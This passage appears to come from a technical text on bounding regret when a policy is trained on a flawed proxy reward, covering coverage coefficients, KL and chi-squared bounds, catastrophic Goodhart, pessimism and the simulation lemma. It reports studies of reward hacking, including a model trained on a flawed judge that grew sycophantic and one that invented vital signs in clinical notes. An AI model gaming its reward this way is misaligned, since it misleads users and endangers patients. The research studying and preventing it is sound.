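The left side is how much the proxy's overestimate grows from the reference policy to the trained policy. The right side is the gain in proxy return minus the gain in true return, so the overestimate grows whenever the proxy return gains more than the true return. In the example, training raises the proxy return from 0.4545 to 0.9 while the true return falls from 0.4455 to 0, so the overestimate grows by 0.891, from 0.009 to 0.9.

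The same problem arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human comparisons of a language model's responses and then trains the language model to score well on it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that the policy may drift too far from the initial model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. They also note that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The occupancy of a prompt-response pair is then the prompt's frequency times the probability of the response given that prompt, so everything below also applies to language models.

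### The largest density ratio

The density ratio $w_\pi(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s,a)/\nu(s,a)$ is the number of times more often a policy $\pi$ visits a state and action than the reference policy does. Its largest value, $C_\pi$, is the coverage coefficient of $\pi$. If the reference policy visits everything that $\pi$ visits, then

$$\langle\mu_\pi,|D|\rangle = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,w_\pi(s,a)\,|D(s,a)| \le C_\pi\,\langle\nu,|D|\rangle.$$

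The equality multiplies and divides by $\nu$, and the inequality replaces each ratio with the largest one. Applying this to both averages in the regret identity gives, for a proxy-optimal policy,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le (C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\langle\nu,|D|\rangle.$$

The reward in the example depends only on the state, so we can compare the share of time each policy spends in each state. The trained policy spends 0.9 of its time in X and the reference policy spends 0.009, so $C_{\hat\pi} = 100$ and the trained policy's average error is at most $100\times 0.009 = 0.9$. The best policy spends 0.9 of its time in L and the reference policy spends 0.891, so the best policy's coefficient is 1.01 and its average error is at most $1.01\times 0.009 \approx 0.009$. Regret is at most the sum of these two bounds, 0.909.

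The trained policy's average error is 0.9, and the change of measure is exact for that policy because all of the error is in X, where the density ratio is largest. Most of the gap between the bound of 0.909 and the true regret of 0.45 comes from dropping the proxy lead. If the error were in L instead, with the same training-data average of 0.009, the trained policy's average error would be zero, but the bound would still be 0.909.

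### The chi-squared divergence

Large density ratios matter less if the policy rarely visits the places where they occur, and we can account for this by averaging the squared ratio instead of taking its maximum. The chi-squared divergence of $\mu_\pi$ from $\nu$ is the average of $(w_\pi-1)^2$ under $\nu$. The average of $w_\pi$ under $\nu$ is 1, because $\mu_\pi$ sums to 1, so expanding the square gives

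$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\nu) = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,w_\pi(s,a)^2 - 1.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the product of the root-mean-squares. Applying it to $w_\pi$ and $|D|$ yields

$$\langle\mu_\pi,|D|\rangle \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\nu)}\;\sqrt{\langle\nu,D^2\rangle}.$$

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses this inequality to bound a reward model's error on the trained policy's responses in terms of the model's error on its own training distribution.

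In the example, the average squared ratio for the trained policy is $0.1\times 1 + 0.009\times 100^2 = 90.1$. The error is either 0 or 1, so its average square is also 0.009, and the bound for the trained policy is $\sqrt{90.1\times 0.009}\approx 0.90$. The bound for the best policy is $\sqrt{1.009\times 0.009}\approx 0.095$, so the total is about 0.996.

The chi-squared bound is tighter when the average error comes from many small errors. Suppose the proxy were off by 0.009 in every state. The average absolute error would be unchanged, so the density-ratio bound for the trained policy would still be 0.9. The root-mean-square error would fall from 0.095 to 0.009, and the policy's chi-squared bound would be $\sqrt{90.1}\times 0.009\approx 0.085$. Its actual average error would be 0.009.

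We can improve the total by applying Cauchy–Schwarz once to the difference $\mu_{\pi^*}-\mu_{\hat\pi}$ instead of separately to each policy. A constant added to $D$ then cancels, so the variance of the error replaces its average square:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,\big(w_{\pi^*}(s,a)-w_{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_\nu(D)}.$$

In the example this gives 0.900 instead of 0.996.

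Both bounds are weak when the trained policy does something that the reference policy almost never does. If a policy spends 0.9 of its time in a set of states where the reference policy spends one millionth of its time, the average squared ratio is at least $0.81/10^{-6} = 810{,}000$. The root-mean-square error would have to be below 0.0005 to bring the bound below 0.45. This limitation matters when the reference policy is poor, because a much better policy may have to do things that the poor one hardly ever does.

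### The KL divergence

RLHF usually limits the distance from the reference model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio under the policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\nu) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\ln\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\nu(s,a)}.$$

The matching change of measure is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function $F$ and any distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$,

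$$\langle\mu,F\rangle \le \mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu) + \ln\langle\nu,e^F\rangle.$$

To prove it, multiply and divide by $\mu$ inside the last average, leaving out the places where $\mu$ is zero. This shows that $\langle\nu,e^F\rangle$ is at least the average of $e^{F-\ln(\mu/\nu)}$ under $\mu$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\ln\langle\nu,e^F\rangle \ge \langle\mu,F\rangle - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\nu)$, and rearranging gives the result. Setting $F=\lambda|D|$ for any $\lambda>0$ and dividing by $\lambda$, we get

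$$\langle\mu_\pi,|D|\rangle \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\nu) + \ln\langle\nu,e^{\lambda|D|}\rangle\Big].$$

The trained policy in the example has a KL divergence of $0.9\ln 100\approx 4.14$. With $\lambda=1$ the bound is 4.16, which is useless because no error exceeds 1. The bound is smallest at $\lambda\approx 7.3$, where it is 0.93.

| Average absolute error in the example | Trained policy | Best policy | Sum |
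|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Largest density ratio | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.909 |
| Chi-squared, each policy separately | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.996 |
| KL, with the best $\lambda$ | 0.93 | 0.024 | 0.957 |

The KL bound is more useful when the policy stays close to the reference. If all errors lie between 0 and 1, the best $\lambda$ gives a bound of at most $\langle\nu,|D|\rangle + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A KL divergence of 0.02 then raises the average error by at most 0.1.

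The KL divergence is never more than $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, so a policy with a small chi-squared divergence also has a small KL divergence. The converse fails because a huge density ratio on a tiny share of the policy's time can add little to the KL divergence, which depends on the ratio's logarithm. To compensate, the KL bound includes the average $\langle\nu,e^{\lambda|D|}\rangle$, which weights large errors exponentially. If that average is infinite for every $\lambda>0$, the bound is vacuous.

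### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this gap in the KL bound reflects a real failure. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every $t>0$. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a quantity that exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ is heavy-tailed. They prove that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, there is another distribution whose mean is as large as we like and whose KL divergence from the reference is as small as we like.

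Their construction moves a little probability into the far tail by raising the probability of exceeding a threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so outcomes above $t$ contribute at least $c$ to the mean. If $q$ is the original probability of exceeding $t$, the KL divergence is roughly $(c/t)\ln\big((c/t)/q\big)$. For $q=t^{-3}$, the logarithm grows far more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. With $c=10$ and $t=10^6$, the divergence is about 0.0003 and the contribution to the mean is at least 10. With a light tail such as $q=e^{-t}$, the logarithm is about $t$ and the divergence stays near $c$. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed references, bounding the KL divergence bounds the mean.

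The chi-squared divergence does reflect the change. It is about $10^8$ in the numerical case because the density ratio is $10^{13}$ on the outcomes above the threshold. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound requires only that the average squared error be finite, which it is for a tail of $x^{-3}$.

Kwa and colleagues extend the construction to policies in environments where transitions are deterministic and the return depends only on the final state. Text generation meets both conditions because each step appends a token and the reward model scores the finished text. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies with almost no KL divergence from the base model have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but a true reward no better than the base model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

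They prove that weakening the KL penalty towards zero makes the true reward grow without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. They say that the error and the true reward don't seem to be independent in practice. In the example with two destinations, the error isn't independent either, since it occurs only in X.

These theorems show that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random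 tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences and found none that a policy could exploit with a small KL divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove it, and both reward models are small by today's standards.

Later results are consistent with KL penalties helping on ordinary reward models. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. If errors may be heavy-tailed, the designer can limit the range of the reward, which Kwa and colleagues mention, or change the divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence,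 which has an adjustable order $\alpha$. Order 2 gives $\ln(1+\chi^2)$, and the limit as the order approaches 1 is KL. For any order above 1, a fixed limit on the divergence also limits the reward inflation if the tails are sub-Weibull, a class that includes many tails heavier than exponential but none as heavy as $x^{-3}$.

### Where the data have no mass

If the reference policy never goes to X, the measured error in the example is zero, and the density ratio, chi-squared divergence and KL divergence of the trained policy are all infinite. Even a better proof could not give a useful bound. Suppose the true reward in X is either 0 or 1 and the data contain no visits to X. An algorithm sees the same data in both cases, so it goes to L with the same probability $q$. If X is worth 0, the algorithm's regret is $0.45(1-q)$. If X is worth 1, the best policy always goes to X and the algorithm's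 regret is $0.45q$. The two regrets add up to 0.45, so the algorithm loses at least 0.225 in one of the cases.

Long and Han (2022), in *Perturbational Complexity by Distribution Mismatch*, turn this argument into a limit on all algorithms. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$, and restrict how rough the reward can be. They define roughness with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. For each sample, the algorithm picks a state and action and observes the reward plus noise of standard deviation 1.

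The central quantity, $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, measures how large an error's average can be under some policy when the error is small on the data. For a fixed data distribution $\nu$, let $\mathcal{G}_\nu$ be the set of functions in the reward class whose root-mean-square under $\nu$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Each $\nu$ is scored by the largest average that any function in $\mathcal{G}_\nu$ has under the state-action distribution of any policy at any step, and $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest such score over all $\nu$. If $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ is large, then whatever data one collects, some error with root-mean-square at most $\varepsilon$ on the data has a large average under some policy.

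Long and Han prove that when the transitions are known, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of $\Delta(1/\sqrt n)$ from $n$ samples. The proof compares an environment whose reward is zero everywhere with one whose reward is $g$ at a single time step and zero otherwise. If the root-mean-square of $g$ on the sampled pairs is at most $1/\sqrt n$, the data are similar enough that the probability of any given output differs by at most 1/2 between the environments. But some such $g$ lets a policy earn at least $\tfrac23\Delta(1/\sqrt n)$. The best achievable return in the first environment is zero, so no single estimate can be within $\tfrac13\Delta(1/\sqrt n)$ of the best return in both. In at least one of them, the algorithm's estimate is wrong by at least $\tfrac13\Delta(1/\sqrt n)$ with probability at least 1/4. An algorithm that finds a good policy can estimate its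 return by running it, so the limit also applies to finding good policies.

Long and Han also prove an upper bound in terms of the same quantity for a simple algorithm with known transitions. The algorithm fits the reward at each step by least squares to samples from the best $\nu$, then computes the optimal policy for the fitted reward. With high probability, this policy loses at most a constant times $H\,\Delta(1/\sqrt n)$, up to a logarithmic factor. The algorithm needs $Hn^2$ samples, while the lower bound is for $n$, so the rates do not match. The quantity can still separate problems that are solvable with a reasonable amount of data from those that aren't.

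Density ratios give an upper bound on $\Delta$. If some data distribution keeps $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ below $M$ for every policy, then $\Delta(1/\sqrt n)$ is at most $2M/\sqrt n$. Good coverage is sufficient for a small $\Delta$ but not always necessary, because an algorithm can extrapolate very smooth rewards to places it has not sampled.

Without either advantage, problems can be intractable even with known transitions and two actions. In Long and Han's example, the state is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and the actions move it a small step in either direction along one coordinate at a time. Over a long enough task, a policy can steer close to any point on the sphere, so the data would have to cover all of it. They show that this leads to the curse of dimensionality, in which the rate at which more data reduces the error becomes arbitrarily slow as the dimension grows.

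### Which policies the data must cover

Maximizing the proxy as fitted requires good coverage of both the best policy and the trained policy. The trained policy isn't known before training, so a guarantee made then has to assume coverage of every policy that might result. In small environments such coverage can be easy to get. If the reference policy in the example flipped a fair coin, its occupancies would be 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and no policy would have a density ratio above 2. An average error of 0.009 on that data would limit regret to $(2+2)\times 0.009 = 0.036$. This is less than the gap of 0.45 between the two deterministic policies, so the regret would be zero.

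Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy instead of the best one removes the need to cover the best policy. The loss against the reference policy is

$$J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R) - J(\hat\pi,R) = \langle\nu,D\rangle - \langle\mu_{\hat\pi},D\rangle - \big[J(\hat\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)\big].$$

The data give $\langle\nu,D\rangle$ and running the two policies gives the proxy gain, so only the trained policy's average error needs a change of measure. In the example, the density-ratio bound on that error gives a loss of at most $-0.009 + 0.9 - 0.4455 = 0.4455$, which equals the true loss.

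Pessimism removes the need to cover the trained policy. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe it as lowering rewards where the reward model is uncertain. Suppose we know a margin $b(s,a)$ that is at least as large as $|D(s,a)|$ everywhere, and train on $\tilde R - b$. The error of this lowered proxy is $D+b$, which lies between 0 and $2b$, so the proxy never overestimates. In the regret identity the trained policy's average error can then only lower the regret, and

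$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le 2\,\langle\mu_{\pi^*},b\rangle.$$

The regret is small if the margins are small wherever the best policy goes, however poorly the data cover everything else.

Suppose again that the reference policy never visits X and the proxy reward there is 1. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 1 in X is large enough. If the data show that the proxy is correct in $s_0$ and L, the margins there can be 0. The lowered proxy is 0 in X, so the trained policy goes to L. If X is really worth 0, the bound and the regret are both zero. If X is worth 1, the regret is 0.45 and the bound is 1.8, because the data do not cover the best policy. Pessimism therefore does not contradict the argument that some algorithm must lose 0.225. It keeps the policy from going to X without evidence that X is good, but the policy then misses any reward X would have given.

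Researchers who study learning from fixed data call coverage of the best policy alone single-policy concentrability. Xiao (2022) makes a similar distinction in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, using a coefficient that compares the best policy's state distribution with the distribution of start states. Xiao notes that this coefficient can be finite when coefficients that cover other policies are infinite.

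### Second-order bounds for KL-penalized training

The bounds so far are proportional to the absolute or root-mean-square error, so halving every error halves the bound. A KL penalty makes a better rate possible. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound proportional to the variance of the error, so halving every error divides the variance by four. Their setting is a language model that produces an output $y$ in one step. The base model $\pi_0$ has been trained on text, and further training against a reward $f$ maximizes the average of $f$ minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The exact solution is the exponential tilt

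$$\pi_f(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)}.$$

The loss in their theorem is the gap in the penalized true objective, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)/\beta$, between the policy $\pi_R$ tilted by the true reward and the policy $\pi_{\tilde R}$ tilted by the proxy. A small loss means that training on the proxy did nearly as well as training on the true reward with the same penalty. The regret used so far, which is measured against the best policy, can still be large if the penalty keeps both policies near a poor base model.

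The proof follows a path from the proxy to the true reward. Let $R_u = \tilde R + uD$, which is the proxy at $u=0$ and the true reward at $u=1$, and let $\pi_u$ be the policy tilted by $R_u$. Define

$$A(u) = \ln\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta R_u(y)}.$$

Differentiating gives $A'(u) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[D]$ and $A''(u) = \beta^2\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_u}(D)$. The penalized objective of any policy equals a constant minus $1/\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_R$, so the loss is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\tilde R}\|\pi_R)/\beta$. Writing out the tilts shows that this KL divergence is $A(1)-A(0)-A'(0)$, the amount by which $A$ rises above its tangent at the start of the path. Taylor's theorem expresses that amount through the second derivative:

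$$\text{Loss} = \beta\int_0^1(1-u)\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_u}(D)\,du.$$

This is exact. The change of measure comes last. If $\nu$ is the distribution of the labelled data and $C$ is the largest density ratio of any $\pi_u$ to $\nu$, the variance of the error under each $\pi_u$ is at most $C$ times its variance under $\nu$. Since $1-u$ integrates to 1/2,

$$\text{Loss} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,C\operatorname{Var}_\nu(D).$$

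The rate is better because a tilted policy changes smoothly with the reward, whereas the maximizer on the polytope jumps from corner to corner. A small error in the reward moves the tilted policy only slightly from its optimum, and the resulting loss is second order in the size of that move.

The choice between L and X, treated as a single decision, illustrates the theorem. The data come from the base model, which chooses X 1% of the time. The true and proxy rewards are both 0.5 for L, but for X the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is 1.

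| Setting | Probability of X after training | Loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 1.6% | 0.0060 | 0.0081 |
| $\beta=1$, proxy reward in X lowered to 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| $\beta=10$ | 60% | 0.51 | 2.97 |

With a weak penalty, the policy moves to X, the density ratio rises to 60, and the bound becomes useless. The loss of 0.51 exceeds the range of the true reward because it includes the KL term. Coverage therefore matters here too, but only along the path between the two tilted policies.

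### Choosing which outputs to label

The bound on the loss can also help a designer choose which outputs to label when only a few expert labels are available to correct a proxy before training. Dandapanthula and colleagues take the proxy to be an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs. The largest density ratio depends on the unknown true reward, so they consider a class of candidate rewards and look for the data distribution $\nu$ with the smallest worst-case ratio. Let $m(y)$ be the largest probability that any candidate's tilted policy gives to output $y$. The worst-case ratio under $\nu$ is the maximum of $m(y)/\nu(y)$, which is at least the average of that ratio under $\nu$, $\sum_y m(y)$. Sampling in proportion to $m$ makes every ratio equal to this sum, so it minimizes the worst-case ratio. They call the resulting distribution the envelope distribution.

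The argument also works for occupancy measures. In the example with two destinations, a policy can spend at most 0.1 of its time in $s_0$, 0.9 in L and 0.9 in X. These maximums sum to 1.9, so no data distribution keeps every policy's density ratio below 1.9. The fair coin's ratio of 2 is close to this bound.

For language models, Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a limited distance of the original judge. The envelope then has a formula that depends only on the output probabilities of a model trained against the uncorrected judge. One can sample from that model and discard some of its more common outputs, which shifts the sample towards rarer ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that users typically cannot verify the distance assumption, and they support it mainly by showing that the method works in their experiments.

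They also analyse a simplified model with one good output and $K$ bad ones that the judge overrates. The base model produces a bad output with probability $\epsilon$, and each label corrects the judge only on the output it labels. When outputs are drawn from the envelope, correcting every bad one takes on the order of $K\ln K$ labels, and no distribution can do better. Drawing them from the base model takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as many labels.

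An experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes, gave a ratio close to this prediction. A language model answered trivia questions after a user stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labelled answers drawn from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 drawn from the envelope it was 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base model. The experiment allowed only two answers per question and computed the tilts exactly, so it is close to a direct test of the theory.

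A test on clinical notes is more realistic. The model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a judge scored them for completeness, which rewarded inventing vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes, used them to rewrite the judge's instructions, and trained against the new judge. When the labelled notes came from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. With envelope notes, it fell to 1.0%. A reference model's quality rating, 0.651 before training, fell to 0.563 with base-model notes and rose to 0.658 with envelope notes. That gain is tiny, so the result is better evidence that the method prevents harm than that it improves notes. The ratings also came from another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, because physician review was not available for thousands of notes.

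## Adding a change of environment between training and deployment

So far, we have assumed that the policy acts in the environment where it trained. In practice, the training and deployment environments often differ. A robot may learn to walk in a simulator and then work in a building, and a game-playing agent may meet levels unlike those in training. Even if the policy stays the same, it then spends its time in different states, so an error that hardly mattered in training can cause a large loss.

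Let $\mu_0^{\text{tr}}$ and $p_{\text{tr}}$ be the start distribution and transition probabilities in training, and $\mu_0^{\text{dep}}$ and $p_{\text{dep}}$ those in deployment. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor are the same in both. The labels "tr" and "dep" on a return or an occupancy measure mark the environment in which the policy runs.

### Splitting the deployment regret

Let $\hat\pi$ maximize the proxy return in training, and let $\pi^*$ have the highest true return in deployment. The regret identity applies within any one environment, so in deployment

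$$\text{Regret}_{\text{dep}}(\hat\pi) = \langle\mu^{\text{dep}}_{\pi^*},D\rangle - \langle\mu^{\text{dep}}_{\hat\pi},D\rangle + \big[J_{\text{dep}}(\pi^*,\tilde R) - J_{\text{dep}}(\hat\pi,\tilde R)\big].$$

Without a change of environment the bracket could not be positive, and we dropped it. Now it can be, because $\hat\pi$ maximized the proxy in training and another policy may do better on the proxy in deployment. The bracket is at most

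$$L = \max_\pi J_{\text{dep}}(\pi,\tilde R) - J_{\text{dep}}(\hat\pi,\tilde R),$$

which is the proxy return that the policy gives up because of the change. The deployment regret therefore satisfies

$$\text{Regret}_{\text{dep}}(\hat\pi) \le \langle\mu^{\text{dep}}_{\pi^*},|D|\rangle + \langle\mu^{\text{dep}}_{\hat\pi},|D|\rangle + L.$$

The two averages of $|D|$ measure error in the objective, and they are large when the proxy is inaccurate in the situations that policies reach in deployment. The loss $L$ measures lost competence, and it is large when the policy does badly even on the proxy. If the proxy equals the true reward, only $L$ remains, as when a robot trained on dry floors slips on wet ones. If the policy still maximizes the proxy in deployment, $L$ is zero and only the reward error can cause regret.

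We can bound $L$ if the simulation error $|J_{\text{dep}}(\pi,\tilde R) - J_{\text{tr}}(\pi,\tilde R)|$ is at most $\eta$ for every policy $\pi$. Let $\pi'$ be the best policy for the proxy in deployment. Its proxy return falls by at most $\eta$ when we move it to the training environment. In training, $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi'$, and the return of $\hat\pi$ falls by at most $\eta$ when we move it to deployment. Hence $L\le 2\eta$, or $L\le 2\eta+\delta$ if training stopped $\delta$ short of the maximum. Lobel and Parr (2024) use the same argument in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* to bound the loss of a policy trained in an approximate model of its environment.

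### Changed start states

Suppose that only the start states change. If a policy $\pi$ always started in state $s_0$, it would have some occupancy measure $\mu_\pi^{s_0}$. Its actual occupancy measure is the average of these, weighted by the start distribution:

$$\mu_\pi^{\text{dep}}(s,a) = \sum_{s_0}\mu_0^{\text{dep}}(s_0)\,\mu_\pi^{s_0}(s,a).$$

Let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio $\mu_0^{\text{dep}}(s_0)/\mu_0^{\text{tr}}(s_0)$ over all start states. The occupancy measure of $\pi$ is an average over start states, and no weight in that average grows by more than a factor of $\kappa$, so $\mu_\pi^{\text{dep}}(s,a)\le\kappa\,\mu_\pi^{\text{tr}}(s,a)$ for every state and action. If $\pi$ has coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ in training, its average absolute error in deployment is at most $\kappa\,C_\pi\,\langle\nu,|D|\rangle$.

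For example, suppose that 1% of training runs start in $s_0$ of the two-destination example, and that the proxy is correct on all other runs. In deployment, half of the runs start in $s_0$. The proxy-optimal policy goes from $s_0$ to X, so its average absolute error is $0.01\times 0.9 = 0.009$ in training and $0.5\times 0.9 = 0.45$ in deployment. Its regret also grows fifty-fold, from 0.0045 to 0.225. The growth reaches the limit of $\kappa=50$ because all of the error is in runs that start in $s_0$, which is rare in training. If the error were the same on every run, its average would not change in deployment.

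Competence behaves the same way. When training and deployment have the same transitions, a single policy maximizes the proxy from every start state, so the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ on the proxy is an average of nonnegative shortfalls, one for each start state. Reweighting the start states multiplies that average by at most $\kappa$, so $L\le\kappa\delta$. An exact maximizer loses no competence as long as training included every start state that occurs in deployment. But a policy that is 0.01 short of the maximum in training can be 0.5 short in deployment if $\kappa=50$.

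### The simulation lemma

Changed transitions are harder to handle because small differences accumulate over a run. The standard tool is a lemma from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which presents algorithms that provably reach a near-optimal return with limited experience. These algorithms estimate the environment from data, so their analysis requires a bound on how far an error in the estimate can shift a policy's value. According to Lobel and Parr, the original lemma limited the error in each transition probability separately, and later work replaced this with a limit on the total error over all next states. The later version appears below.

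Fix a policy, and let $P(s'\mid s)$ and $\hat P(s'\mid s)$ be its probabilities of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in the two environments. Let $r$ and $\hat r$ be its expected rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that in every state the sum of $|P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)|$ over next states is at most $\varepsilon_T$ and the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. A transition error of $\varepsilon_T=0.1$ means that 5% of the probability goes to the wrong next states, since every bit of misplaced probability counts once where it is missing and once where it turns up. The simulation lemma gives

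$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The proof is recursive. Write each value as an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, then add and subtract $\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)V(s')$:

$$V(s)-\hat V(s) = \big[r(s)-\hat r(s)\big] + \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s)-\hat P(s'\mid s)\big]V(s') + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s)\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

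The difference in rewards is at most $\varepsilon_R$. The sum with $P-\hat P$ does not change if we subtract a constant from every $V(s')$, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers of size at most $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, and the sum contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$. The remaining sum is an average of value differences one step later. If $M$ is the largest value difference in any state, that sum contributes at most $\gamma M$. Therefore

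$$M\le\varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma M,$$

and solving for $M$ gives the lemma.

The split compares the same proxy reward in two environments, so $\varepsilon_R=0$. In normalized units, the lemma then gives $\eta\le\gamma\varepsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$.

### The tight bound

The recursive proof adds a new transition error at every step, even if the two environments have already diverged completely. With $\varepsilon_T=0.1$, the errors add up to 2 after 20 steps, which is the largest possible distance between two state distributions, and to 10 after 100 steps.

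Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking the overlap, the probability that the two distributions share. At time $t$ the overlap is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities, which equals 1 minus half the distance between the distributions. It starts at 1, since both runs begin in the same state. At each step, at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_T/2$ of the shared probability moves to the same next states in both environments, so the overlap at time $t$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$. With $\varepsilon_T=0.1$, this lower bound is about 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.006 after 100, and it never falls below zero.

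The reward difference at time $t$ has two sources. On the shared probability, the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon_R$. On the rest, they differ by at most 1. If $o_t$ is the overlap, the expected rewards therefore differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon_R)\,o_t$. Replacing $o_t$ with its lower limit and summing over time with the discount gives

$$|V(s)-\hat V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

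The table compares the two bounds for a transition error of 0.1 and no reward error, in unnormalized values.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Recursive bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that attains this bound, so no bound that uses only these quantities can be smaller. Each environment has two states, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. In the first environment, both states always return to themselves. In the second, the reward-1 state moves to the reward-0 state with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$ at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon_T/2=0.05$, the value of the reward-1 state is 100 in the first environment and $1/(1-0.99\times 0.95)\approx 16.8$ in the second, a difference of 83.2. The 5% chance of leaving has the same effect on this state's value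 as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to about 0.94.

For very small errors, the recursive bound is nearly as good as Lobel and Parr's because, as they show, it is the linear approximation to theirs. With $\varepsilon_T=0.0001$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the recursive bound is 0.495 and theirs is 0.493. The recursive bound exceeds the largest possible value when $\varepsilon_T$ is above $2(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.02 at $\gamma=0.99$.

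The split uses the simulation error twice, and twice 83.2 is more than 100, the largest possible value. The loss can reach 100. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms. In deployment, room A gives a reward of 1 at every step and room B gives 0. In the training simulator, the agent has a 5% chance per step of falling from room A into a dead end that gives 0, and a 5% chance per step of moving from room B to a place that gives 1 at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, room A has a value of 16.8 in the simulator and room B has a value of 83.2. Training therefore sends the agent to room B, where it gets no reward in deployment and loses the 100 it would have received in room A. The reward function is correct throughout, so the whole loss is lost competence.

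### Weighting transition errors by occupancy

Both versions of the lemma assume that the transition error is at most $\varepsilon_T$ in every state, but a simulator may be accurate in most states and poor in a few. We can weight each error by how often it matters. Run $\pi$ in deployment and keep track of the values it would have in training. If the start states are the same, the telescoping argument behind the performance difference lemma gives

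$$J_{\text{dep}}(\pi,R)-J_{\text{tr}}(\pi,R) = \gamma\sum_{s,a}\mu^{\text{dep}}_\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[p_{\text{dep}}(s'\mid s,a)-p_{\text{tr}}(s'\mid s,a)\big]V^\pi_{\text{tr}}(s').$$

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes a similar result for one policy in two environments.

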